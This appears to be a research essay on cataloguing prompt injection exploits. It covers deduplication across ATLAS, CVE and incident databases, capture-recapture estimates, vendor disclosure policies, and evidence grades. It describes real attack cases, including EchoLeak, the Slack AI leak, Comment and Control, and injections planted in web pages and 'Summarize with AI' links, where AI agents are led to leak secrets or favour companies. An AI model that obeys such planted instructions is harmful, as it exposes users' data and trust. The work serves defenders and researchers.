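The same exploit most often appears in several catalogs because they share a source. All five Slack records go back to PromptArmor's research, so together they count as one piece of evidence that the attack worked. Slack's fix is better confirmation than more summaries of that research. The useful confirmation of EchoLeak also came from the vendor, Microsoft, which fixed the flaw and gave it a CVE number.

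Software also copies records from one catalog to another. EchoLeak has an ATLAS case and a CVE number, and AVID's tools can import both, so running both imports without checking for duplicates would add EchoLeak to AVID twice. It could then reach genai-incidents by five routes: ATLAS, CVE data, the AI Incident Database, and the two copies in AVID.

CVE numbers don't correspond one-to-one with exploits either. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* reports that Aim Labs gave Microsoft several attack chains, which share one CVE number. A catalog of demonstrations could reasonably list the link version and the image version separately. Willison's summary describes data leaking when the victim clicks a link, but the article he links to is about an attack that requires no click. Similarly, Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* describes two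 attack scenarios from one blog post.

One attack can also have several CVE numbers. Suppose an injection makes a mail assistant write a dangerous link, and a separate flaw in a browser lets the link run a program. The two vendors can fix their flaws independently, so each flaw gets its own number under the CVE rules, even if the researcher published one post and one video about the whole attack.

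Inconsistent dates and names make duplicates harder to recognise. EchoLeak's date is January 2025 (discovery), May 2025 (the fix, and MITRE's date for the case) or June 2025 (publication), depending on the record. MITRE didn't add its case until 30 June 2026, so sorting by entry date would put it more than a year after the other records. Positive Technologies describes EchoLeak as "AI command injection", while BleepingComputer describes it as a data leak.

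### Matching the records

No single field is enough to find every duplicate. A collector can start with the most exact evidence and leave the slow work until last:

1. Match on CVE number. Search the full text of each record, since both press reports on EchoLeak give the number only in the body of the article.
2. Match on the address of the original source, after removing tracking codes and following redirects. Use the finder's own post where possible, because one news article may cover several flaws.
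3. Match on product, finder and a date window, requiring all three to agree. Treat the results as candidates.
4. Read the candidates and decide whether they describe the same flaw, the same demonstration or the same attack on a victim.

The first step works well for EchoLeak but finds nothing for the Slack case. It would also miss most of ATLAS, because only two of the 18 prompt injection exercises numbered 0029 to 0063, EchoLeak and the Semantic Kernel flaw, have a CVE number in their summaries or references.

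The second step should catch the Slack case, but the post has two addresses. MITRE cites the copy on PromptArmor's Substack newsletter, while PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* is on the company's own website. EchoLeak has the same problem. The CVE record links to Aim's website, while MITRE links to an article on Cato's website with the same title as the one Willison linked to. Reddy and Gujral's paper, *EchoLeak*, also has a second address because they published it in a conference series with a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. A collector needs to keep a list of addresses known to lead to the same text and add to it by hand.

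This step can also fail if the records are downloaded too early. The CVE record had no link to Aim's post until 4 August 2025, nearly eight weeks after publication. Anyone who downloaded the records in July and never refreshed them would have missed it.

The third step depends on a sensible time window. MITRE's EchoLeak date is accurate only to the month, so it could fall up to 41 days before the CVE record became public. A 60-day window would include both dates but not Aim's discovery in January, so the collector should compare publication dates only with other publication dates wherever the records allow it.

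The finder's name helps distinguish entries because several flaws affect the same product. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page lists one incident, number 1218, dated 4 July 2025, 23 days after EchoLeak became public. That incident is a different flaw, found by Zack Korman, which let users read files through Copilot without leaving an entry in the audit log. A program that matched entries only by product and date would wrongly merge the two, and a person who relied on that page would conclude that the database had nothing on EchoLeak. SearchLeak, which Varonis published a year later, is another likely false match.

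The candidates also conflict in places. The security company Aviatrix links CVE-2025-32711 to an attack that spreads through a company's cloud systems, and labels it "exploited in the wild". Microsoft found no such exploitation, CISA recorded none, and the accounts of Aim's research describe no spread through cloud systems. Aviatrix also gives a severity score of 7.5, while Dark Reading reports 9.3. The dataset should keep both values with their sources and let a person decide, because a rule that automatically took the more alarming value would record a demonstration as an attack.

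The merged record should keep every source identifier. For EchoLeak, these are AML.CS0059, CVE-2025-32711, PT-2025-25212 and reports 5307 and 5329, plus the dates of Willison's entry and of each download. The collector can then undo a match that turns out to be wrong. The identifiers also show which catalogs had the exploit, which is needed to estimate how many exploits all of them missed.

### How one survey combined four databases

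May, Krüger and Leich faced the same problem on a larger scale in *SoK*, a 2024 survey of AI incidents that threatened safety or security. On 2 January 2024, they downloaded four databases: the AIAAIC repository, a collection of AI incidents and controversies (1,294 records); the AI Incident Database (632); Where in the World is AI?, which maps incidents (423); and AVID (48).

| Stage | Records left |
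|---|---|
| All four databases | 2,397 |
| Real events from 2014 to 2023 with surviving sources and a risk to safety or security | 648 |
| After removing duplicates | 442 |
| After a closer check of relevance | 240 |

In the survey, 206 of the 648 records (32%) were duplicates. This is a useful warning for anyone combining catalogs, but the rate for prompt injection could be very different. The survey covers every kind of AI incident, and about a third of the final 240 involve self-driving or driver assistance systems. Press coverage of a car crash probably produces different overlaps from a researcher's blog post. The survey also excludes hazards that had not yet led to an event, a rule that would remove most published prompt injections if applied strictly.

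Of the 240 incidents in the final set, 183 came from AIAAIC and 27 from the AI Incident Database, though the AI Incident Database may have had more of them. May and colleagues write that the three smaller databases largely repeat entries in AIAAIC, so when they found a duplicate, they probably kept the AIAAIC copy. Each remaining entry has an identifier from one database, such as AIID-352 for the hijacked Twitter bot. Readers can use it to trace the entry to a source, but not to tell whether the other databases had the entry too.

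May removed the duplicates and checked the classifications of the final entries himself. Another person would probably have decided some cases differently, especially where two records covered different parts of the same story. The study's harmonised entries are public, so others can at least check the result.

### Estimating the exploits that no catalog has

Overlap between catalogs complicates counting records, but it can help estimate how many exploits are missing. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake probably contains many more fish than they caught the first time.

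With two catalogs, the estimated total number of exploits is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of exploits in each catalog and m is the number in both.

Suppose catalog A has 60 prompt injection exploits, catalog B has 40, and 12 are in both. Catalog A then contains 30% of B's exploits. If B is a fair sample of all the exploits, A should also contain about 30% of the total, so the total is about 60 / 0.30 = 200. The two catalogs contain 88 different exploits (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 are in neither.

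The calculation assumes that an exploit's presence in A does not affect its chance of being in B. Copying breaks this assumption. If B copies 20 more records from A, its total rises from 40 to 60 and the overlap rises from 12 to 32. The estimate then falls from 200 to about 113, although the actual number of exploits has not changed.

| Invented case | n1 | n2 | m | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
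| Catalogs choose independently | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| B copies 20 more records from A | 60 | 60 | 32 | 113 |
| B copies all of A | 60 | 88 | 60 | 88 |
| Independent catalogs, but the collector misses four matches | 60 | 40 | 8 | 300 |

Each record that B copies from A adds one to both n2, the number of exploits in B, and m, the number in both catalogs. Because m is smaller than n2, it grows by a larger proportion, which lowers the estimate of the total number of exploits. If B copies everything in A, the estimate equals the number of exploits already on record, as if the catalogs had missed nothing.

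Two catalogs can list the same exploit without copying each other. If the editors of both read Willison's blog, the exploits he covers are more likely to appear in both. So are exploits that have clever names or affect famous products. May and colleagues call their four databases independent, but separate management doesn't make them independent enough for this method if they draw on the same news.

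Other errors push the estimate up. It rises to 300 in the last row of the table, where the collector fails to recognise four of the 12 shared exploits, perhaps because PromptArmor's post has two addresses. Catalogs with opposite inclusion rules also share too few records. ATLAS mostly lists demonstrations and the AI Incident Database mostly records harms, so a small overlap between them partly reflects what each one accepts. These errors don't reliably cancel out the effect of copying.

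A small overlap also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. Even if every assumption held in the first example, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 265. The real overlaps are probably no larger, because ATLAS has few prompt injections and the AI Incident Database has even fewer.

A collector could improve the estimate by tracing how each record entered its catalog and leaving out copies. Imported records are fairly easy to recognise, but it's harder to tell whether editors added a record because they saw it in another catalog. MITRE's EchoLeak case cites the CVE record, so its editors knew of that record, but they might have included such a prominent attack anyway. Until someone accounts for these dependencies, capture-recapture is more useful for showing how much they affect the estimate than for estimating the number of prompt injections. It also can't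 count exploits that had no chance of reaching either catalog.

### One report for several catalogs

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose dealing with the problem earlier, when somebody first reports a flaw. They compared 12 reporting systems, including those of ATLAS, AVID and the AI Incident Database, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that the forms require different information and use different categories. A researcher reporting one flaw to those three catalogs would have to complete 28 required fields (15 for ATLAS, seven for the AI Incident Database and six for AVID) and would repeat many of the same answers.

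FLARE-AI is an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a report in a standard format that software can read. The researcher can just download the report, or can choose recipients from a list of AI developers, security agencies and catalogs. FLARE-AI then sends it through their software interfaces or official email addresses. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. People from the nonprofits behind the AI Incident Database and AVID helped write it, so those two catalogs are more likely to use it.

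If PromptArmor had sent the Slack flaw to several catalogs this way, their editors would have started with the same product name, finder and description. Much of the third matching step would be unnecessary, and the second might be too if every catalog kept the link to the original post. The person reporting a flaw also states at the start of the form whether it has already caused harm, so the editors would have started with the same answer.

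FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it would not create a single master catalog. Each recipient would still decide whether to publish a record, what date to give it and what to call it. Matching records across catalogs would be nearly automatic only if every recipient kept a shared identifier from the original report alongside its own. Even then, the system could help little with existing records, and not at all with disclosures that researchers publish without using it.

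Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions of the system with security researchers, who filed reports on flaws they had already found. They have yet to measure whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes. If it succeeds, duplicates will be easier to recognise but also more common, since one submission can go to many catalogs at once. Capture-recapture would then work even less well, because a large overlap might show only that researchers had chosen to submit to the same catalogs.

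## Findings that vendors keep private

Capture-recapture can't count vendor-internal findings, which are flaws and attacks that a system's maker or operator knows about but hasn't published in identifiable form. Nobody outside the vendors knows how many there are, but a few have become public, usually because a researcher published them.

### How a known flaw stays private

The best-documented way that findings stay private is the bug bounty, in which a vendor pays a researcher for a report and may then close the case without telling the public. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which he found with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review,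 Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent, three AI agents used in GitHub projects. Instructions planted in a project's comments could make the agents reveal secret keys and access tokens.

All three companies paid for the report, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* gives the payments as $100 from Anthropic, $500 from GitHub and $1,337 from Google. Anthropic paid the least, although it had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. In an interview with The Register that ThreatCluster reposted, Guan objected that some users had tied their projects to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the flaw. If he had kept quiet, outsiders might have seen only a few unexplained code changes.

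Vendors can also fix a hosted service without anyone noticing. On 20 February 2026, OpenAI fixed a flaw that let injected instructions smuggle data out of ChatGPT conversations through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. Users had nothing to install. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reports that Check Point Research found the flaw and described it, so users could learn what had been wrong.

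An older example shows how many fixes a catalog can miss. *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2024) lists seven AI products and how their makers responded to the leak through image addresses. By November 2023, six had fixed it: Bing Chat, Claude, Azure AI, Google's Vertex AI, Discord and Google Bard. OpenAI had decided not to fix it in ChatGPT. The 13 indirect injection cases in ATLAS include this leak only for ChatGPT and Bard.

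Third, a vendor can rule that a report doesn't describe a security flaw. Rehberger told Anthropic that Claude could read instructions written in invisible characters. According to his slides from April 2024, the company did not, or did not yet, see this as a security risk. A 2026 press article reposted by ThreatCluster criticizes AI vendors for still answering reports with phrases such as "expected behavior" and, at best, quietly adding a warning to their documentation.

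Internal red teaming, in which a company's own staff or contractors attack its product, leaves even less evidence. If they find and fix an injection flaw before launch, no released version contains it. GitLab did publish a CVE record for a flaw that one of its employees had found, but companies can also keep such findings private. Liaghati and Baker (2024), in slides for a MITRE project, invited companies to submit "successful red teaming exercises" to a private database, so they evidently expected companies to have some.

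Finally, a company whose assistant has leaked a client's mail may tell only the vendor, under a contract that forbids both to discuss it. There is no good public example involving prompt injection, which is unsurprising, since naming the victim would end the confidentiality. The closest evidence concerns AI security more broadly. *Position*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, compares nine databases of AI incidents and flaws as they stood in June 2025, and only one relies on anonymous reports. That database has 32 entries, and the comparison doesn't show how many are injections.

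### Which reports vendors invite

Whether a flaw becomes public depends partly on whether its finder has anywhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a 2025 study by three University of Edinburgh researchers, examined 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. The researchers searched standard security files, bounty platforms and the web for reporting policies. They found policies for 168 companies. For the other 96 (36%), they couldn't find even an email address for security reports.

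Ten of the companies ran private bounty programmes, whose terms only invited researchers could read. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. The study's researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by topic, after two of them had separately coded the same 100 units and largely agreed. They then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

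| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is less encouraging than it sounds, because it rests on 14 mentions among 264 companies. At least 250 companies have no policy or one that doesn't explicitly cover prompt injection. Some vendors also accept an injection only if it leads to something worse, such as running code on a server, much as Microsoft requires a security impact. Vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws include a lack of demonstrable impact and, in five instances, results that nobody can reliably reproduce. The second reason is a poor fit for prompt injection,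 because an attack that works one time in ten can still empty a mailbox.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor's policy didn't mention them, yet the company fixed an injection that let an attacker run code. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host bounty programmes, have added OWASP's categories to their submission forms, so a researcher can file an injection with the 49 vendors in the study that use such platforms and don't mention AI, though she can't tell beforehand whether the vendor will accept it.

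The study also compared the policies with 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 359 research papers. About 320 of the incidents involved vendors whose policies mention AI. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these, system failures for 25% and misinformation for 15%. Policies and papers concentrate on technical attacks, so they match the recorded incidents poorly.

This mismatch is weak evidence about prompt injection, because the study doesn't count injection incidents separately. The nearest categories, attacks on AI systems and a lack of capability or robustness, total 29%, but a system can lack capability without anyone attacking it. The researchers point out that technical flaws may be missing from the AI Incident Database because vendors fixed them quietly or nobody noticed the attacker.

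The study dates its collection of 1,130 incidents to December 2024, but Incident 1003 is the theft from AIXBT's wallet in March 2025, so either the date or the total must be wrong. The study also concludes that vendors responded to prompt injection faster than to model extraction, based partly on a note about prompt injection in the policy of Asana, a project management software company. It dates the note to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, but Willison didn't propose the term "prompt injection" until September 2022. The date is probably wrong, or the note was about something else. Without the note, the case for a fast response is much weaker.

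### MITRE's private exchange

Companies that won't publish an incident may still share it privately. MITRE (2024) announced its AI Incident Sharing initiative for this purpose in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community. Members receive anonymised data about incidents in deployed AI systems.

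*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the details that would help defenders: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Its report format is based on STIX, a standard for exchanging data about security threats. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), Liaghati said that the form has few required fields, to make sharing easier, and that MITRE anonymises incidents so that companies needn't worry about their reputations. According to her slides with Baker, MITRE keeps the submissions in a protected database under a data sharing agreement.

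None of these documents lists the details that MITRE removes. MITRE would have to remove the victim's name, and it might also have to remove the product and the exact date, since a rarely used product could reveal the customer. But a collector needs the product, finder and date to match records that have no CVE number or shared source. If MITRE published its anonymised incidents, a collector couldn't tell which, if any, duplicated cases already in ATLAS or the AI Incident Database.

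The number of shared incidents is also unknown. Liaghati and Baker's slides include a dashboard of incident data, but it is labelled "notional". In May 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing as a goal for the year. Cunningham and Dotter reviewed the wider project a year later and counted over 45 new techniques and subtechniques, over ten defences and over 20 case studies for ATLAS, but they gave no figure for shared incidents. Even a total would be hard to interpret, because contributors are invited to submit successful red-team exercises, so the database may mix tests with attacks.

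AI developers have another private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its slides for a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list exploitable flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities as subjects for sharing. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting to governments, and it advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. This makes sense if the aim is to get competitors to talk to one another, but it doesn't put the information in a public record.

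### Success rates and bounty totals

AI companies publish some figures about prompt injection. A system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, may give the share of test attacks that succeeded, and a company may announce how much it has paid in bounties. Neither figure can become a row in a dataset of exploits, because a row has to describe one flaw, demonstration or attack in a named product, with a date and a source.

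Suppose a system card reports that 2% of 1,000 attacks on a browser agent succeeded. If the developer tried 50 scenarios 20 times each, the 20 successes could all come from one scenario, so that the agent failed in 2% of scenarios, or they could come from 20 different scenarios, so that it failed in 40%. Someone compiling a catalog couldn't tell from the card's figure whether to add one entry or 20, or what to write in them.

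The rate also depends on which attacks the developer chose, as it did in AVID's scans of Kimi K2, and on which safeguards were switched on. Two developers' success rates are comparable only if both ran the same tests under the same conditions.

A system card can warn customers about a weakness without recording an exploit. According to the headline of *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, one vendor's system card predicted the Comment and Control attack. Such a prediction helps anyone deciding whether to install the tool, but someone compiling a catalog would have had no demonstration to record until Guan made the attack work.

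Bounty totals are even harder to convert into a number of exploits because rewards vary so much. Google paid more than 13 times as much as Anthropic for the same pattern of attack. Of the 33 bounty programmes in the Edinburgh study with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. A company that announces $1 million in bounties could therefore have paid for a handful of serious flaws or hundreds of small ones, and most of them might have nothing to do with prompt injection.

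A count of the reports a vendor receives may overstate the number of flaws, because several people may report the same one. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh to report it in six weeks. This wasn't a prompt injection, but researchers who use similar AI tools to look for injections will probably duplicate each other's findings too. A vendor could avoid double counting by publishing how many distinct injection flaws it has confirmed in each product and how many of them attackers have used.

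### The case for secrecy

Vendors have good reasons to keep quiet about an open flaw, since a public description could help attackers before users are protected. In ordinary software, researchers commonly give the vendor up to 90 days to release a fix before they publish. Fixes for prompt injection often leave the model itself vulnerable, so vendors rely on what SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* calls "complicated and ad hoc guardrails". Even after a vendor closes a gap in these guardrails, a detailed post about it could help an attacker find another.

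AI has also shortened the time between a fix and an attack. Anand used a language model to turn security patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Anand wants shorter deadlines rather than less publication, because other people are probably finding the same flaws. In one of his examples, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others independently found the same kind of flaw and published it within hours.

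His argument is stronger for software that people can download than for a hosted assistant. Attackers can compare the old and new code of a Linux component, but they can't do that with a program on OpenAI's servers. Silence about a hosted flaw probably protects users for a while, especially if the attack is hard to guess. Silence is much harder to defend when users have to update the software themselves. Guan's complaint about Comment and Control was that the vendors hadn't warned people running old versions.

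Researchers sometimes publish their findings before the vendor has fixed every flaw. The security company Oasis described three flaws in Claude.ai that together let an attacker steal data from earlier conversations. When TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reported the findings, Anthropic had fixed only the prompt injection flaw. The attack as described needed that flaw, so publication probably did little harm.

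Bieringer and colleagues argue that applying existing disclosure practices to AI security is "doomed to fail", for reasons beyond the length of the deadline. The usual process assumes that a report leads to a fix, which then makes publication safe. If a weakness has no fix, the waiting period has no natural end. They add that nearly every model has the same known weaknesses, so it matters more to learn which ones attackers are using than to prove again that they exist. A company may also be unable to let outsiders reproduce an incident without revealing a model or data it considers proprietary.

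Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches called disclosure datasets. Vendors would get time to tighten access and add other defences before each release. When a model is secret, the company could show the cause of an incident on a public model instead. An independent body would oversee the reporting. The researchers admit that the cause may be difficult or even impossible to identify, and the demonstration on another model might then show a different flaw.

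Such batches would clearly be better than nothing for people who build defences. They would be less useful to people who collect exploits, because a list of hostile prompts doesn't show which product each one was used against, when, or whether it worked. Companies would probably be most reluctant to share those details.

Vendors also have a much stronger case for keeping the attack method secret than for hiding that the flaw existed. In its record of SearchLeak, Microsoft disclosed almost nothing attackers could use, but it told customers that Copilot had had a critical flaw and that it knew of no attacks. If Microsoft had also named prompt injection as the cause, a collector could have used the record without waiting for Varonis's post. Vendors could publish records this short for most hosted flaws after fixing them.

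Some AI companies are now writing disclosure rules for flaws they find in other people's software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has a five-stage plan for flaws found by AI that lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with reports it makes in January 2027. The deadline doesn't apply to flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic, so it wouldn't have covered Comment and Control.

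### Which way the gap skews a dataset

Private findings make the public total of prompt injections too low and distort comparisons between products. Microsoft publishes CVE records for some flaws in its hosted services, so Copilot can look worse than an assistant whose maker fixes the same flaws without disclosing them. Open-source tools are likely to be overrepresented because their fixes are visible in the code. Business products that outside researchers can't easily test are likely to be underrepresented.

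Public flaws could be more or less serious, on average, than the ones vendors keep private. Thresholds such as Microsoft's keep minor injections out of CVE data, which makes the public flaws look more serious than the full set. But a company has the most to lose by publicising its worst incident, and a flaw that Anthropic rated 9.4 did not get an advisory.

Whether a rejected report becomes public is also hard to predict. A researcher told that her finding is out of scope may drop it, or she may publish it the same day because there is no fix to wait for. If most researchers publish their rejected findings, a vendor with narrow rules could end up with more public records than one that accepts every report and asks researchers not to publish.

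Trends in the number of public records are also unreliable. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* reports that 2023 and 2024 account for 70% of the mentions of AI in vendors' policies. New reporting channels encourage people to look for flaws, but they also give vendors more chances to settle a report privately. The number of public records could therefore rise or fall even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

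The share of findings that are real attacks is the hardest thing to estimate. Suppose a public dataset has 90 demonstrations and 10 successful attacks, so attacks make up 10% of it. If vendors privately know of another 40 attacks and 60 demonstrations, the true share is 25%. If they know of the same 40 attacks but also have 960 successful demonstrations from internal tests, it is about 4.5%. Vendors withhold attacks because of customer confidentiality, and they also keep demonstrations from their own red teams private. Outsiders don't know which kind they withhold more of.

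## Which catalogs separate demonstrated attacks from exploited ones

Several public catalogs separate researchers' demonstrations from real attacks, but none has a label for whether a real attack worked. Anyone collecting incidents needs that label too. In early 2026, Google, Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks each reported prompt injections planted on websites or in links, but none showed that an injection had worked on a real user's assistant.

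### What each label covers

The table compares each catalog's labels with the four grades of evidence: demonstrated, attempted, exploited, and exploited with documented harm.

| Catalog | Label | What the label describes | Grades it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Exercise | Event | Demonstrated |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incident | Event | Attempted or exploited, with or without harm |
| MITRE ATLAS | Feasible | Technique | None, since a laboratory result may not involve a realistic system |
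| MITRE ATLAS | Demonstrated | Technique | At least one demonstration somewhere |
| MITRE ATLAS | Realized | Technique | At least one attempted or exploited case somewhere |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Event | Exploited, some attempted, and tests that harmed outsiders |
| AI Incident Database | Issue | Hazard or flaw | Demonstrated, attempted, or exploited without anyone noticing |
| OECD's monitor | Incident or hazard | Event or trend in the news | "Incident" has included attempts |
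| AVID | Issue, advisory, measurement or detection | Kind of evidence | Any |
| OWASP's Top 10 lists | LLM01 and other codes | Class of risk | Any |
| OWASP's round-ups | No label for evidence | Case | Any |
| CVE records | CISA's "none", "poc" or "active" | Flaw | "Poc" means demonstrated; "active" doesn't separate attempted from exploited |
| KEV | Listing | Flaw | Attempted or exploited |
| genai-incidents | Category | Record | Separates real events from research, but not attempted from exploited |
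| PointGuard's tracker | Severity score | Entry | Any |
| Promptware dataset | Number of stages | Published attack | Any |

ATLAS's maturity labels and OWASP's codes apply to kinds of attack, and CISA's labels and KEV listings apply to flaws, so readers can't use any of them to tell whether a particular case was a demonstration or real exploitation.

The ATLAS case type is the most useful of these labels because it applies to a single event. But its "incident" category covers both the code that never ran in Amazon's Q extension and the tools that Storm-2139's customers used to make sexual images. The AI Incident Database focuses more on outcomes, but it lists harmed and nearly harmed parties in the same field, which doesn't show whether an attack worked.

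### Google's crawl of the public web

Google looked for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. A program first searched for phrases common in known injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. Google then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage as related to the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

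Many of the remaining injections were pranks, requests to add context to a summary, or attempts to promote a business. Some were meant to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious ones were meant to steal data or delete files. Google's example of data theft came from a website author running an experiment, and Google thought its example of file deletion was unlikely to succeed. The study covers only what was on the pages, so it can't show whether any assistant followed the injected instructions. The injections therefore count as attempted attacks at most, and the pranks and experiments may not count as attacks at all.

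Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more pages in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so readers can't tell whether the increase was from 25 pages to 33, which chance could easily explain, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be much harder to dismiss. The archive may also have grown. If one snapshot had 2.2 billion pages and a later one 2.9 billion, the number of malicious pages would rise by about 32% even if they were no more common. Google doesn't report whether it corrected for this.

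Its other main finding, that the attacks were unsophisticated, may partly reflect the search method. Searching for well-known phrases finds copies of well-known injections but could miss new ones. Google acknowledges that it might have missed uncommon wording and that the archive leaves out most social media.

### Unit 42's web pages

A March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, uses data from the company's monitoring of the web. It describes 12 cases in detail and gives percentages for all detections. The most common aim was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). The report doesn't give the total number of detections, so readers can't convert these percentages to counts.

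The most convincing attack was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 had first reported in December 2025. The page contained hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one such page, hidden in different ways, presumably so that at least one would get through. In a section heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but the team writes below it that they are "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of an attack succeeding against ad-checking agents in use.

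Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted because it could see little of which attacks worked. It therefore rated a single hidden line ordering an AI to delete its database as critical, although only an agent that can delete a database could carry it out. Another page tried to make shopping agents buy running shoes, and its hidden text refers to a test. The reference may have been a trick to make the agent comply, which Unit 42 saw elsewhere, or a sign that somebody was running an experiment. Counting every detection as an attack would also include a blogger's page that asks AI readers to print "cabbage" five million times.

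### Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" buttons

On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) described injections that came from ordinary businesses. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft's researchers found buttons whose request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that instruction, it might favour the company weeks later when answering an unrelated question.

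Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies (the post's introduction says "over 50"). The figure counts different wordings, so it doesn't measure how many emails contained the links, how many people clicked them or how many assistants saved anything. The researchers traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to get a website into AI memory, which probably explains why companies in 14 industries used such similar instructions.

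The post shows an assistant saving a false preference, but the website in that demonstration is fictional. For the real companies, Microsoft reports only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The post includes a query that security teams can run to find employees who clicked such links, but it doesn't report any results from that query. Because Microsoft operates Copilot, it was better placed than most to check whether saved memories matched the prompts, although privacy rules may have prevented this.

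The evidence supports "attempted" if companies marketing themselves count as attackers. Microsoft calls them "Legitimate businesses, not threat actors" and compares the practice to adware. The practice fits the definition of prompt injection well enough, since the hidden request serves the company and the user never agreed to it.

Other security companies have since reported injections on live websites. Forcepoint found ten in April 2026, whose aims included fraud and the theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Zscaler documented two campaigns, one posing as software documentation to run a payment scam and the other impersonating a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that both sets of attackers raised their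 pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. This is better evidence of a serious attacker than a stray line on a personal website, but it doesn't show that any agent made a payment.

### Which observations reached a catalog

The OECD cataloged Microsoft's finding within two days, in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), dated 12 February. The entry's machine-written summary labels the finding an AI incident and calls the harm "realized" because Microsoft tracked actual attempts, but attempts don't show that any attack succeeded. The summary also gives the number of companies as more than 50, when Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies.

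The AI Incident Database would probably treat the same finding as an issue, under its rule for aggregate claims. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to be a single incident only if it has common actors and a common objective, and the 31 companies were each promoting themselves. The scam advertisement is a specific event, but buyers of worthless glasses would have lost their money in much the same way if no AI had reviewed the page, so an editor would need evidence that an AI reviewer had let it through.

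AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing* (2026), an entry in a security vendor's tracker, covers the Unit 42 report and rates it critical. Under "observed outcomes", it describes agents sending a user's data to an attacker's address and calling tools that the user hadn't requested. Unit 42 observed pages written to cause these actions but didn't report seeing an agent carry them out. Anyone who trusted the tracker's description would record an attempted attack as an exploited one.

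Google's crawl seems to be missing from all of these catalogs, and it would be hard to place in one because it identifies no single event or product flaw. None of the three findings fits in CVE or KEV, because none identifies a product flaw. None of the three is among ATLAS cases 0025 to 0063.

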